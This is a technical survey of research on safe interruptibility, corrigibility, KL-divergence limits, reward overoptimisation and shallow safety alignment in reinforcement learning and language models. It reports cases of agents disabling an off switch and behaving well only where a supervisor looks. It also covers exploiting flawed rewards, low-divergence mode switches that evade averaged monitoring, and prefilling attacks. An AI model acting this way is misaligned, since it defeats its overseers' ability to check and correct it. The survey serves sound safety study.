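*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes the controls to brake, which slows both cars. He is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close, so the cars get more reward if Bob's car follows dangerously closely. Bob never interrupts his own car, but it still learns from Adam's interruptions.

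This problem remains even if each car is safely interruptible on its own. For Bob's car, Adam's car is part of the environment, and interruptions change how that environment responds. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel only if one measures the divergence for both cars together, and the KL bound then has one term per car. If both cars are interruptible at a step with θ = 0.5, the bound for that step is 1.39 nats.

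The original definition also works poorly when several agents learn together, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and learning may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two requirements. The agents must keep trying every combination of state and actions as θ rises to 1, and the next update must not depend on θ, given the current estimates, state and action.

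Agents that observe everyone's actions meet both requirements with an update such as Q-learning's, but agents that observe only their own actions do not. Suppose two agents each play 0 or 1 and earn a reward only when they match, while interruptions force the first to play 0 and the second to play 1. As the interruptions become more reliable, playing 0 earns the first agent a reward less often, and the agent cannot tell that interruptions are the reason.

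The remedy is to signal all agents whenever any of them is interrupted, and to leave that step out of the learning data. This avoids the bias that came from deleting episodes, because an interruption depends on the current state and actions, not on what they lead to. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that when learning could settle on any of several outcomes, interruptions may still push it towards one of them by making the agents visit some states more often than others.

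### Agents whose actions are modified

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) uses this distinction to separate algorithms that are already safely interruptible from those that would need modification. It lists policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, among those that would need modification.

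*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it accounts for modifications to its actions. In the paper's model, the action the agent carries out can depend in any way on the current state and the agent's whole policy. "Virtual Sarsa", which uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning and ignores the modifications. Ordinary Sarsa, which the paper calls "Empirical Sarsa", accounts for future modifications but not for the one affecting its current action. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get more reward, account for every modification.

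In one experiment, a supervisor checks the agent's policy in a simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and a random error reverses its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. The supervisor aborts the real task if the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in simulation, and the agent then receives −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. The last column gives the average reward implied by that policy.

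| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real task | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and always did it properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scores higher by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious. The KL bound above does not help here because this supervisor responds to the policy itself and intervenes with certainty.

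Ignoring modifications is not always safe. In a second pair of experiments, using environments adapted from Leike and colleagues, an agent could press a button to disable its off switch, or drink whisky that made most of its later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they drank the whisky. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get safe behavior in both cases by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the off switch as part of the agent, but must know in advance which effects the agent should ignore.

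### Limits of the results

The theorems describe long-run behavior, and their schedules can be very slow. On the universal agent's schedule, about one interruption in seven still fails at step 1,000 and one in 14 at step one million. Reaching 99% reliability takes about 10⁴³ steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such schedules account for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so faster ones may work in practice. Langlois and Everitt add that ordinary random exploration does not guarantee that an agent tries everything when a supervisor can modify its actions arbitrarily.

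In an informal experiment, Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa, to balance a pole on a cart, and ended the episode whenever the cart moved too far to the right. Interruptions shifted the cart's average position to the left by 0.06 units under Sarsa(λ) and by 0.09 under Q-learning, although they should eventually stop affecting Q-learning. Möhn drew no firm conclusion. The experiment ended episodes instead of switching policies and did not increase θ over time, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it illustrates that an asymptotic result guarantees little about a finite run.

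The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover irreversible damage such as fatal falls or broken equipment. This is a problem for a method meant to stop a robot at the edge of a cliff, where every interruption that fails to take effect risks a fall. The universal agent's theorem allows for irreversible mistakes, but only because performance is measured by what the agent can still achieve afterwards.

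Scheduled interruptions raise a different problem. If a robot shuts down every night at 2 a.m., its designers want it to finish its task or put down what it is carrying beforehand, but a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if the shutdown will never come. Orseau and Armstrong leave this case open and suggest that it may need a completely different solution.

An agent that accepts every interruption might still lie to its supervisor or build a successor that cannot be stopped. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) addresses both problems as part of corrigibility, the broader property of remaining open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi replaces a single reward with five separate objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Successors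 must inherit the same objectives. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an agent with exactly these objectives waits for approval, leaves the switch working, and tells the truth.

The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker, because it bounds the probability of failure by the total error in learning and planning multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. It also requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest combined reward of one step. One of those margins is smaller than the weight on the fourth objective, and the largest combined reward is more than four times that weight, so this requires γ < 1/9. For such γ, the exponential factor exceeds 400 million over ten steps.

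Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements. However, a randomised check can be efficient over a limited number of steps.

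## How an optimising agent spends a divergence budget

A policy within 10 nats of the reference policy can raise the probability of an event from one in a million to three in four. Whether training for reward would produce such a policy depends on how the agent uses the divergence its designers allow.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Start with an agent that determines the whole history by itself, as a language model does when it writes a single reply. Let G(h) be the return of history h. The penalised objective is

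J(π) = E[G(h)] − β · KL(agent || reference)

Now define a new distribution that multiplies the reference's probability of each history by exp(G(h)/β) and then normalises:

π*(h) = ρ(h) exp(G(h)/β) / Z, where Z = Σₕ ρ(h) exp(G(h)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives G(h) = β ln[π*(h)/ρ(h)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference's probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π || π*)

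The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, often called the exponentially tilted policy, and its score is β ln Z. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which Ziegler and others later adopted for language models.

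The tilted policy also achieves the highest return possible at its divergence. Any other policy with the same divergence incurs the same penalty but has a lower score, so its return must be lower. A suitable penalty can therefore have the same effect as a hard limit.

The tilted policy uses none of this divergence on changes that do not raise the reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that two replies with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. If the reference gives one correct proof nine times as often as another, so does the tilted policy.

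Real training only approximates this optimum. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained a Qwen3.5-9B model on two small tasks, choosing which of 8 safety tests to run next and choosing which of 12 steps to take next in checking a physics solution. They used the tilting formula to predict how the probability of each choice would change, and the predictions had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 with the measured changes. But the model moved less than the formula predicted, as if the penalty were 3.0 to 3.5 times its nominal value. Song and Zhu estimated this factor from the same training runs.

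### Environments with chance in them

An agent can choose its actions but not the environment's replies. Tilting whole histories ignores this, because it also makes lucky observations more likely.

Suppose the child's mother always gives advice worth 1, while the father's advice is worth 4 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Both are worth 1 on average. The reference policy asks the father with probability 0.1, and β is 1. Tilting whole histories would raise that probability to 0.37, but only because it would also raise the probability that the father's advice is good from 25% to 95%. A child who asked him that often would diverge from the reference by 0.26 nats and still earn 1 on average.

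The correct solution works backwards from the end of the episode, one decision at a time. Let V(h) be the best achievable penalised return from history h onwards, with V = 0 at the end, and let Q(h, a) be the same quantity after the agent has chosen action a. Then

Q(h, a) = E[r + V(hao)]

V(h) = β ln Σₐ ρ(a | h) exp(Q(h, a)/β)

π*(a | h) = ρ(a | h) exp([Q(h, a) − V(h)]/β)

where E averages over the observation o, which includes the reward r. The second line is the soft Bellman equation. At the last decision, the agent faces the one-choice problem already solved, with Q in place of G, so its best score is β ln Z, which is V. At the decision before that, each action leads to an immediate reward and a known V, so the agent again faces a one-choice problem. The chain rule justifies treating the decisions separately, because it makes the total penalty a sum of per-step penalties.

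The equations take a plain average over observations and a "soft maximum" over actions. The soft maximum is close to the average under the reference policy when β is large and close to the best available value when β is small. In the example, Q is 1 for both parents, so the child keeps to the reference policy. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these equations, with estimates in place of the true values of Q, in an algorithm that learns from expert demonstrations.

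### One expensive switch

Often, the way to earn more reward with the least divergence is to make one choice that is unlikely under the reference policy and then follow that policy. Suppose a language model has some mode of writing, such as flattering the user. The reference policy enters this mode at the start of a reply with probability e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, and then stays in it with probability 0.999 at each step.

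If the reference policy enters the mode with probability e⁻¹⁰, an agent that always enters it uses ln(1/e⁻¹⁰), or 10 nats, of divergence. If the reference stays in the mode with probability 0.999 at each step, staying with certainty adds ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats per step. The agent can otherwise write exactly as the reference would within the mode, which adds no divergence. Entering the mode and staying there for 200 steps therefore uses about 10.2 nats.

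| Steps in the mode | Total, nats | Average per step, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.2 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.002 |

If the reference policy enters a mode with probability e⁻¹⁰ and then stays in it, an agent that always enters that mode uses only about 10 nats in total. This is within the 10 to 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed in their experiment with the Mixtral language model. If the reference instead chose the mode afresh at each step, with the same probability, the agent would use 2,000 nats over 200 steps.

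The agent that switches modes averages 0.051 nats per step, but about 98% of its divergence comes from one decision, which changes the whole reply. A designer who sees only the average might imagine an agent that departs slightly from the reference everywhere, for example by raising the probability of some action from 0.10 to 0.21 at every step. As replies get longer, the average falls and the switch becomes harder to detect from it. Plotting the divergence at each position would reveal the switch.

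A very small reward per step can make the switch worthwhile. Suppose each step in the mode earns an extra 0.1β. In a single decision, that advantage would change the reference's odds by only about 10%. Over 200 steps it adds up to 20β, while the penalties for staying in the mode total only 0.2β. Under the soft Bellman equation, the odds of entering then rise by a factor of at least exp(19.8), from 1 in 22,000 to at least 18,000 to 1 in favour. The agent accepts the large penalty on the first decision because the later rewards, minus the later penalties, outweigh it.

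### Raising the limit gradually

One proposal for cautious AI deployment is to start from a policy known to be safe and raise the permitted KL divergence from it in small steps. Its supporters accept that new capabilities sometimes appear abruptly, but argue that gradual deployment with slowly rising stakes is still much safer than using a system for something unprecedented and important. They add that a pretrained language model has learned most of its concepts before any training towards goals, so later training should disturb those concepts less. The plan also assumes that monitoring will reveal problems at a small divergence, while the harm is still tolerable.

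Critics object that a KL limit works against random changes but not against an optimiser. The danger may lie in a small part of the policy, so there could be an unsafe policy within a modest divergence of every policy known to be safe. The critics agree that gradual deployment is safer than a sudden jump, but doubt that it is available in practice. They also suspect that training towards goals changes the concepts closest to those goals the most.

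The mode-switch example supports the objection's main premise. A random change of 10 nats would almost never alter the one decision that matters, whereas an optimiser finds that decision if changing it increases reward. But the example also partly favours the supporters, because a small limit keeps the mode rare. By the exact event bound, a limit of 0.01 nats allows the agent to enter the mode in at most 0.3% of replies. The maximum rises to 2% at 0.1 nats, 14% at 1 nat and 57% at 5 nats. An agent that used its full budget at 0.1 nats to enter the mode would do so about ten times in 500 replies, so a monitor who could recognise the mode would have ample warning.

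The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can recognise and survive the early cases. Gradual limits help with flattery, which people can see and correct. They help much less if a single case is a disaster, or if the agent misbehaves only after an observation that never occurs in testing, because that misbehaviour adds almost nothing to the average divergence.

The plan also requires keeping the known-safe policy as the reference. Song and Zhu reset the reference after each round of training. They note that if every round reached its optimum, m rounds with penalty β would be equivalent to one round with penalty β/m.

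### Best-of-n sampling

An agent can also optimise without training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n replies from the reference, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that the divergence of this procedure from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n and can be far lower. Many papers state this upper bound as the exact value.

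The formula comes from looking at ranks. Give each reply a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the reference's replies that score lower. If every reply is individually very unlikely, u is uniform under the reference. The highest of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and its divergence from uniform is

∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. When some replies are common, several values of u correspond to the same reply. Moving from ranks to replies then discards information, which can only reduce the divergence.

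Beirami and colleagues give the example of a reference with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With n = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence is 0.685. The true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, which is the divergence of a policy that always returns the better output, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest reply is much less than 1.

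Best-of-n limits rare events far more tightly than its divergence alone does. It returns one of n draws from the reference, so if the reference produces some kind of reply with probability q, best-of-n produces it with probability at most nq. For n = 1,000, the divergence is at most 5.9 nats. An arbitrary policy with that divergence could produce a one-in-a-million reply 48% of the time, but best-of-1,000 can produce it at most 0.1% of the time. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such cap on its probability ratios, so it can make a single high-divergence switch.

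### When the proxy improves and the true reward falls

The reward in all these calculations is whatever the agent optimises, which is usually an imperfect proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as an agent optimises a proxy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because human judgements would have been too expensive. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with this model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

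In both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, the gold score first rose with the divergence and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of KL(agent || reference), they fitted

gold score (best-of-n) = d(α − κd)

gold score (reinforcement learning) = d(α − κ ln d)

where α and κ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2κ) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting value at e² times the divergence of its peak, or about 7.4 times. That curve cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The best-of-n formula passed a stronger test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about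 10 nats.

Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. Larger agents gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence as those of smaller agents. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so the same number of nats can correspond to different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting reward, while tiny, well-targeted changes can transform behaviour within a small divergence budget.

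Most of their runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The same shape later appeared in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the curve from reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

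Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise and add a limit from the data. In their model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of these replies relevant. If the agent learns about rewards only from M comparisons and has a budget of K nats, its gain in gold reward is at most

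σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the sub-Gaussian bound on expected return. The part with M holds because the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln N). M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, raising the budget above 6.4 nats does not raise the bound. Doubling the data raises this limit only to 7.1 nats. If a designer expands the budget in proportion to the data, the agent will soon be optimising errors in the proxy.

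The theoretical model does not account for the way real reward models generalise between similar replies, but the predicted pattern still held in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and optimised by best-of-n sampling or by tilting. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

### Heavy-tailed errors

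An agent can achieve a very large proxy reward with a small divergence if extreme rewards are not rare enough under the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error, and ask how often each takes extreme values under that policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᵗˣ with t > 0.

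Suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the reference policy, for every x above 1. An agent could make rewards above 10,000 occur once in every 1,000 replies, instead of once in 100 million, and otherwise copy the reference policy. This raises the average proxy reward by about 20 and uses 0.0105 nats of KL divergence. Making rewards above a million occur once in 100,000 replies gives the same gain but uses only 0.00015 nats. If the probability of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ instead, any policy with that gain would need at least about 17 nats.

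Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, for any target average proxy reward and any positive divergence budget, some policy exceeds the target while staying under the budget. The result covers language models, because the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference's as the divergence approaches zero. The agent's average proxy reward can then grow without limit while its average true reward ends up no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

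The tilting formula shows the same failure. For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(G/β) is infinite at every β, so Z is infinite and the penalised objective has no best policy, however large the penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that training might still do something useful, since the policies in their proof are only one family that scores well. But they think that if the divergence is capped, the true reward would probably stay near the reference's level, because lowering the quality of ordinary replies would free some of the budget for more extreme errors.

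Light tails prevent the failure if the error is also independent of the true reward. In that case, exp(G/β) is the product of a factor for the error and a factor for the true reward. The error's factor cancels when the agent's distribution is normalised, so the true reward rises exactly as it would if the agent optimised it directly with the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero, provided that both the error and the true reward are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit.

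Independence is a strong assumption, and they say real reward models seem to violate it. Gao and colleagues' results suggest the same, since the gold score would not have fallen if the proxy had only added well-behaved independent noise.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail their scores have. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal, although the shape of their distribution on random tokens was less clear. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. An agent that gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its replies would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The tests therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these models, but a reward from another source, such as money earned, could have much heavier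 tails.

### KL penalties in current training

Much recent training uses a bounded reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the final answer is correct, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. There is no learned reward model to exploit, which weakens one of the main reasons for a KL penalty, and developers no longer agree on whether to use one.

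*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a leading open model, describes a training objective that keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. Among smaller projects, *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that the penalty was "not a critical regularizer" in its tests but kept it for the final model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty and the reference model because the reference model and the model being trained did not fit together in the memory of two graphics processors. These reports show that the penalty was optional but still in use at or near the frontier in late 2025, though an open model's report is weak evidence about how closed developers train.

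Without a penalty, the agent may still stay fairly close to the reference policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute this to training that starts from the reference and rarely continues until the policy stops changing. Their explanation gives no upper limit on the divergence in nats, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay close.

Where developers do apply a penalty, they have to estimate it from sampled text. Let r be the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the agent's. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimates of the per-token divergence:

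- K1: −ln r
- K3: r − 1 − ln r

K1 and K3 both have the right average, because r averages 1 under the agent. In the child's original decision, K1 is 1.609 for the father and −0.588 for the mother, while K3 is 0.809 for the father and 0.212 for the mother. Both average 0.511 nats, but K3 is never negative and varies less.

An estimate of the KL divergence with the right average can still push the agent in the wrong direction. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which it differentiates to update the model. Shah and colleagues worked out the consequences of each choice for text freshly sampled from the agent, and tested them on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

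| Estimate and placement | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

The models trained with the correct gradient did better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside their training. Yet GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt, normally puts K3 in the loss.

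That choice changes which divergence the agent minimises. The gradient of K3 in the loss is the average of −r times the gradient of ln π. Since r is ρ/π, averaging under the agent gives a sum weighted by ρ, which is the gradient of KL(reference || agent) at each token. Minimising this divergence only weakly discourages behaviour that is unlikely under the reference. In the mode-switch example, if the agent already enters the mode half the time, the true penalty rises at 10 nats per unit of probability, but the penalty minimised by using K3 in the loss rises at only 2.

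*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the K3 estimator by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that generated the text. Differentiating the product gives the gradient of KL(agent || reference) at each token. As Shah and colleagues note, this corrects only the token-level gradient, so it omits an early token's effect on later divergence. For a mode switch, the gradient therefore includes the divergence from entering the mode but omits the much smaller divergence from staying in it.

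### Where in a response the divergence falls

*Sparse but Critical* compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards and found that often more than 80% of token positions, and in some cases more than 98%, kept almost the same distribution, even when training used no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The paper measured change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2, so its results do not give the total KL divergence in nats.

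*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found a similar pattern in safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, where a model begins either to refuse or to comply. This makes models vulnerable to "prefilling" attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that the shallowness follows from the training objective. Suppose training minimises λ times the expected harm of a reply plus KL(agent || reference). Young proves that the harm gradient at position t is the covariance between the expected harm given the first t tokens and the gradient of ln π for token t. If the first k tokens determine how harmful the reply will be, later tokens cannot change the expected harm, so the covariance at their positions is zero.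 Young calls k the "harm horizon". Further optimisation of the same objective does not move the model away from the reference after token k.

The soft Bellman equation also shows that an optimising agent has no reason to diverge from the reference policy once the outcome is settled. When every continuation is equally harmful, Q is the same for every action, so the best policy copies the reference exactly.

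For less clear-cut cases, Young defines the harm information at a position as the average variance in expected harm that its token causes. When λ is small, the KL divergence at that position is at most proportional to λ² times the harm information. This upper bound explains why positions with little harm information change little, but not how much the others change. The harm horizon is also an idealisation, because a response's first words do not strictly determine its harm. A model that has written "Sure, here is how" can still stop and refuse. But once a model has learned to refuse, it rarely produces such openings during training, so it gets little practice at recovering from them.

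To remedy this, Young adds a reward for recovery after openings that an attacker might supply. Beyond the harm horizon, a reward of size s for starting to recover adds s to the log-odds of doing so. If the reference policy recovers 1% of the time, a reward of 5 raises the rate to 60%.

Other recent methods move the decision to a later position. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades, as Young's analysis would predict. But both versions differ from the original base model throughout the reply, because they assess first and the base model answers immediately. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports a high divergence from the base model throughout its replies to safety prompts.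 Some of that divergence may likewise come from the new reply format, so it alone does not show that the model would recover from a harmful opening.

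## When the reference policy is a learned imitation

The value of limiting divergence from a reference policy depends on how good that policy is. Cohen and colleagues studied how much protection a KL limit gives when the reference is a prediction of a trusted policy rather than the policy itself, and concluded that such a limit is not reliable for controlling an advanced agent.

The trusted policy that supplies example behaviour is the demonstrator, written τ. The predictive model trained on those examples is the imitator.

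### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Training makes KL(demonstrator || imitator) small, and the designer's limit makes KL(agent || imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(agent || demonstrator). KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so this third quantity can exceed the sum of the other two, as Cohen and colleagues show with a counterexample.

In the running example, suppose the demonstrator never asks the father, the imitator asks him with probability 0.01, and the agent asks him with probability 0.02. Then KL(demonstrator || imitator) is 0.010 nats and KL(agent || imitator) is 0.004 nats, but KL(agent || demonstrator) is infinite. Shrinking the two probabilities together makes the first two divergences arbitrarily small, but the third stays infinite.

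An agent with a larger budget can depart much further. Let q be the probability that the imitator shows, during an episode, a behaviour that the demonstrator never shows. That mistake adds ln[1/(1 − q)] nats to KL(demonstrator || imitator), while an agent that always shows the behaviour needs a divergence of only ln(1/q) nats from the imitator.

| Imitator's probability q | Added to KL(demonstrator \|\| imitator), nats | Divergence the agent needs, nats |
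|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.000045 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | 20.7 |

Training barely penalises such mistakes. Cutting the behaviour's probability q from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in a billion improves the imitator's average loss by less than 0.00005 nats per episode, which would be very hard to detect. Sampling from the imitator would also rarely reveal the behaviour.

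### Bayesian imitators

A careful imitator leaves some probability on things the demonstrator would never do because its data cannot rule them out. Bayesian imitation makes this precise. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each model ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights summing to one. After each action it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales. Its prediction is the weighted average, or mixture:

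ξ(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(a | h)

where w(ν | h) is the model's weight after history h, its posterior weight.

This imitator is excellent by the usual standard, KL(demonstrator || imitator). If the true demonstrator τ is on the list, with prior weight w(τ), the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least w(τ) times the demonstrator's probability. The log of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most ln[1/w(τ)], and so is the KL divergence, however long the demonstrator acts. With a prior weight of one in a thousand, the total is at most about 6.9 nats.

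But the same argument applies to every other model on the list. Any candidate policy ν, including a dangerous one, has a divergence of at most ln[1/w(ν | h)] from the mixture after history h. An agent can therefore adopt any policy to which the imitator still assigns positive probability, though the bound on the divergence is larger for less probable policies.

Suppose the child's imitator has two models. In model A, the child always asks the mother. In model B, the child asks the mother until the family moves to another town, and asks the father after that. Model A starts with 1,000 times the weight of model B. Years of asking the mother in the old town do not change this ratio, because both models predicted each of those actions with certainty. On the first day in the new town, the mixture still gives asking the father a probability of 1 in 1,001.

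An agent that asks the father every day from then on diverges by 6.9 nats on the first day and by zero after that. The mixture treats the agent's actions as further evidence about the demonstrator, much as a language model continues whatever transcript it receives, so the first question to the father rules out model A and gives model B all the weight from the second day. If the weights stayed fixed while the agent acted, it would diverge by 6.9 nats every day.

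### Solomonoff induction and Kolmogorov complexity

Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for the broadest Bayesian imitator, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions. A program of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations start with more weight.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A million repetitions of one letter have low complexity, since a short program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than a list of the tosses can produce them.

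No computer can calculate the Solomonoff mixture exactly, but a program can approximate it more closely the longer it runs. Cohen and colleagues use it as an idealisation of very careful and open-minded prediction. They argue that if a KL limit fails with this idealised imitator, it may also fail as practical imitators improve.

### Theorem 1

Let E be an event that happens for the first time at step t, and let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, which assigns a score to each history. For any value v below the best achievable from that point, Theorem 1 states that some policy achieves more than v while its divergence from the mixture over all later steps is at most

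Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + c bits

Here c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The number u is the target value v multiplied by the mixture's probability of the observations so far. This rescaling lets a program check whether it has reached the target. "Achievable" means achievable according to the agent's predictions of its environment, which also come from a Solomonoff mixture.

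The proof has the same structure as the example of the family that moves:

1. Take any program s on the imitator's list and build a partner s′. Until E happens, s′ runs s. Once E has happened, s′ ignores s and runs a planner that searches for actions until it finds a policy that exceeds the target.
2. The partner needs only the original program, a description of E, a description of U, the target and some fixed code to connect them. It is therefore at most Δ bits longer than s, and its prior weight is at least 2⁻ᐃ times that of s, where the exponent is −Δ.
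3. Before E, the two programs predict exactly the same things, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. This holds for every program on the list, so all the partners together have at least a share 2⁻ᐃ of the posterior weight.
5. After E, all the partners follow the same plan. The mixture therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2⁻ᐃ times the planner's probability.

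The log ratio of the planner to the mixture is then at most ln(2^Δ) = Δ ln 2 for every sequence of actions and observations. The KL divergence is an average of these log ratios, so it is also at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. The preprint's statement of the theorem divides Δ by log 2, but according to its proof, Δ should be multiplied by log 2. The printed bound is about 2.1 times the correct one in nats, so it is still true but looser than necessary.

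No term in Δ measures how a real demonstrator would respond to E. If the demonstrator would never follow the planner's policy, the planner's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, so any finite budget on that divergence would rule out that policy. But the planner's divergence from the imitator is finite and does not grow as the planner acts for longer.

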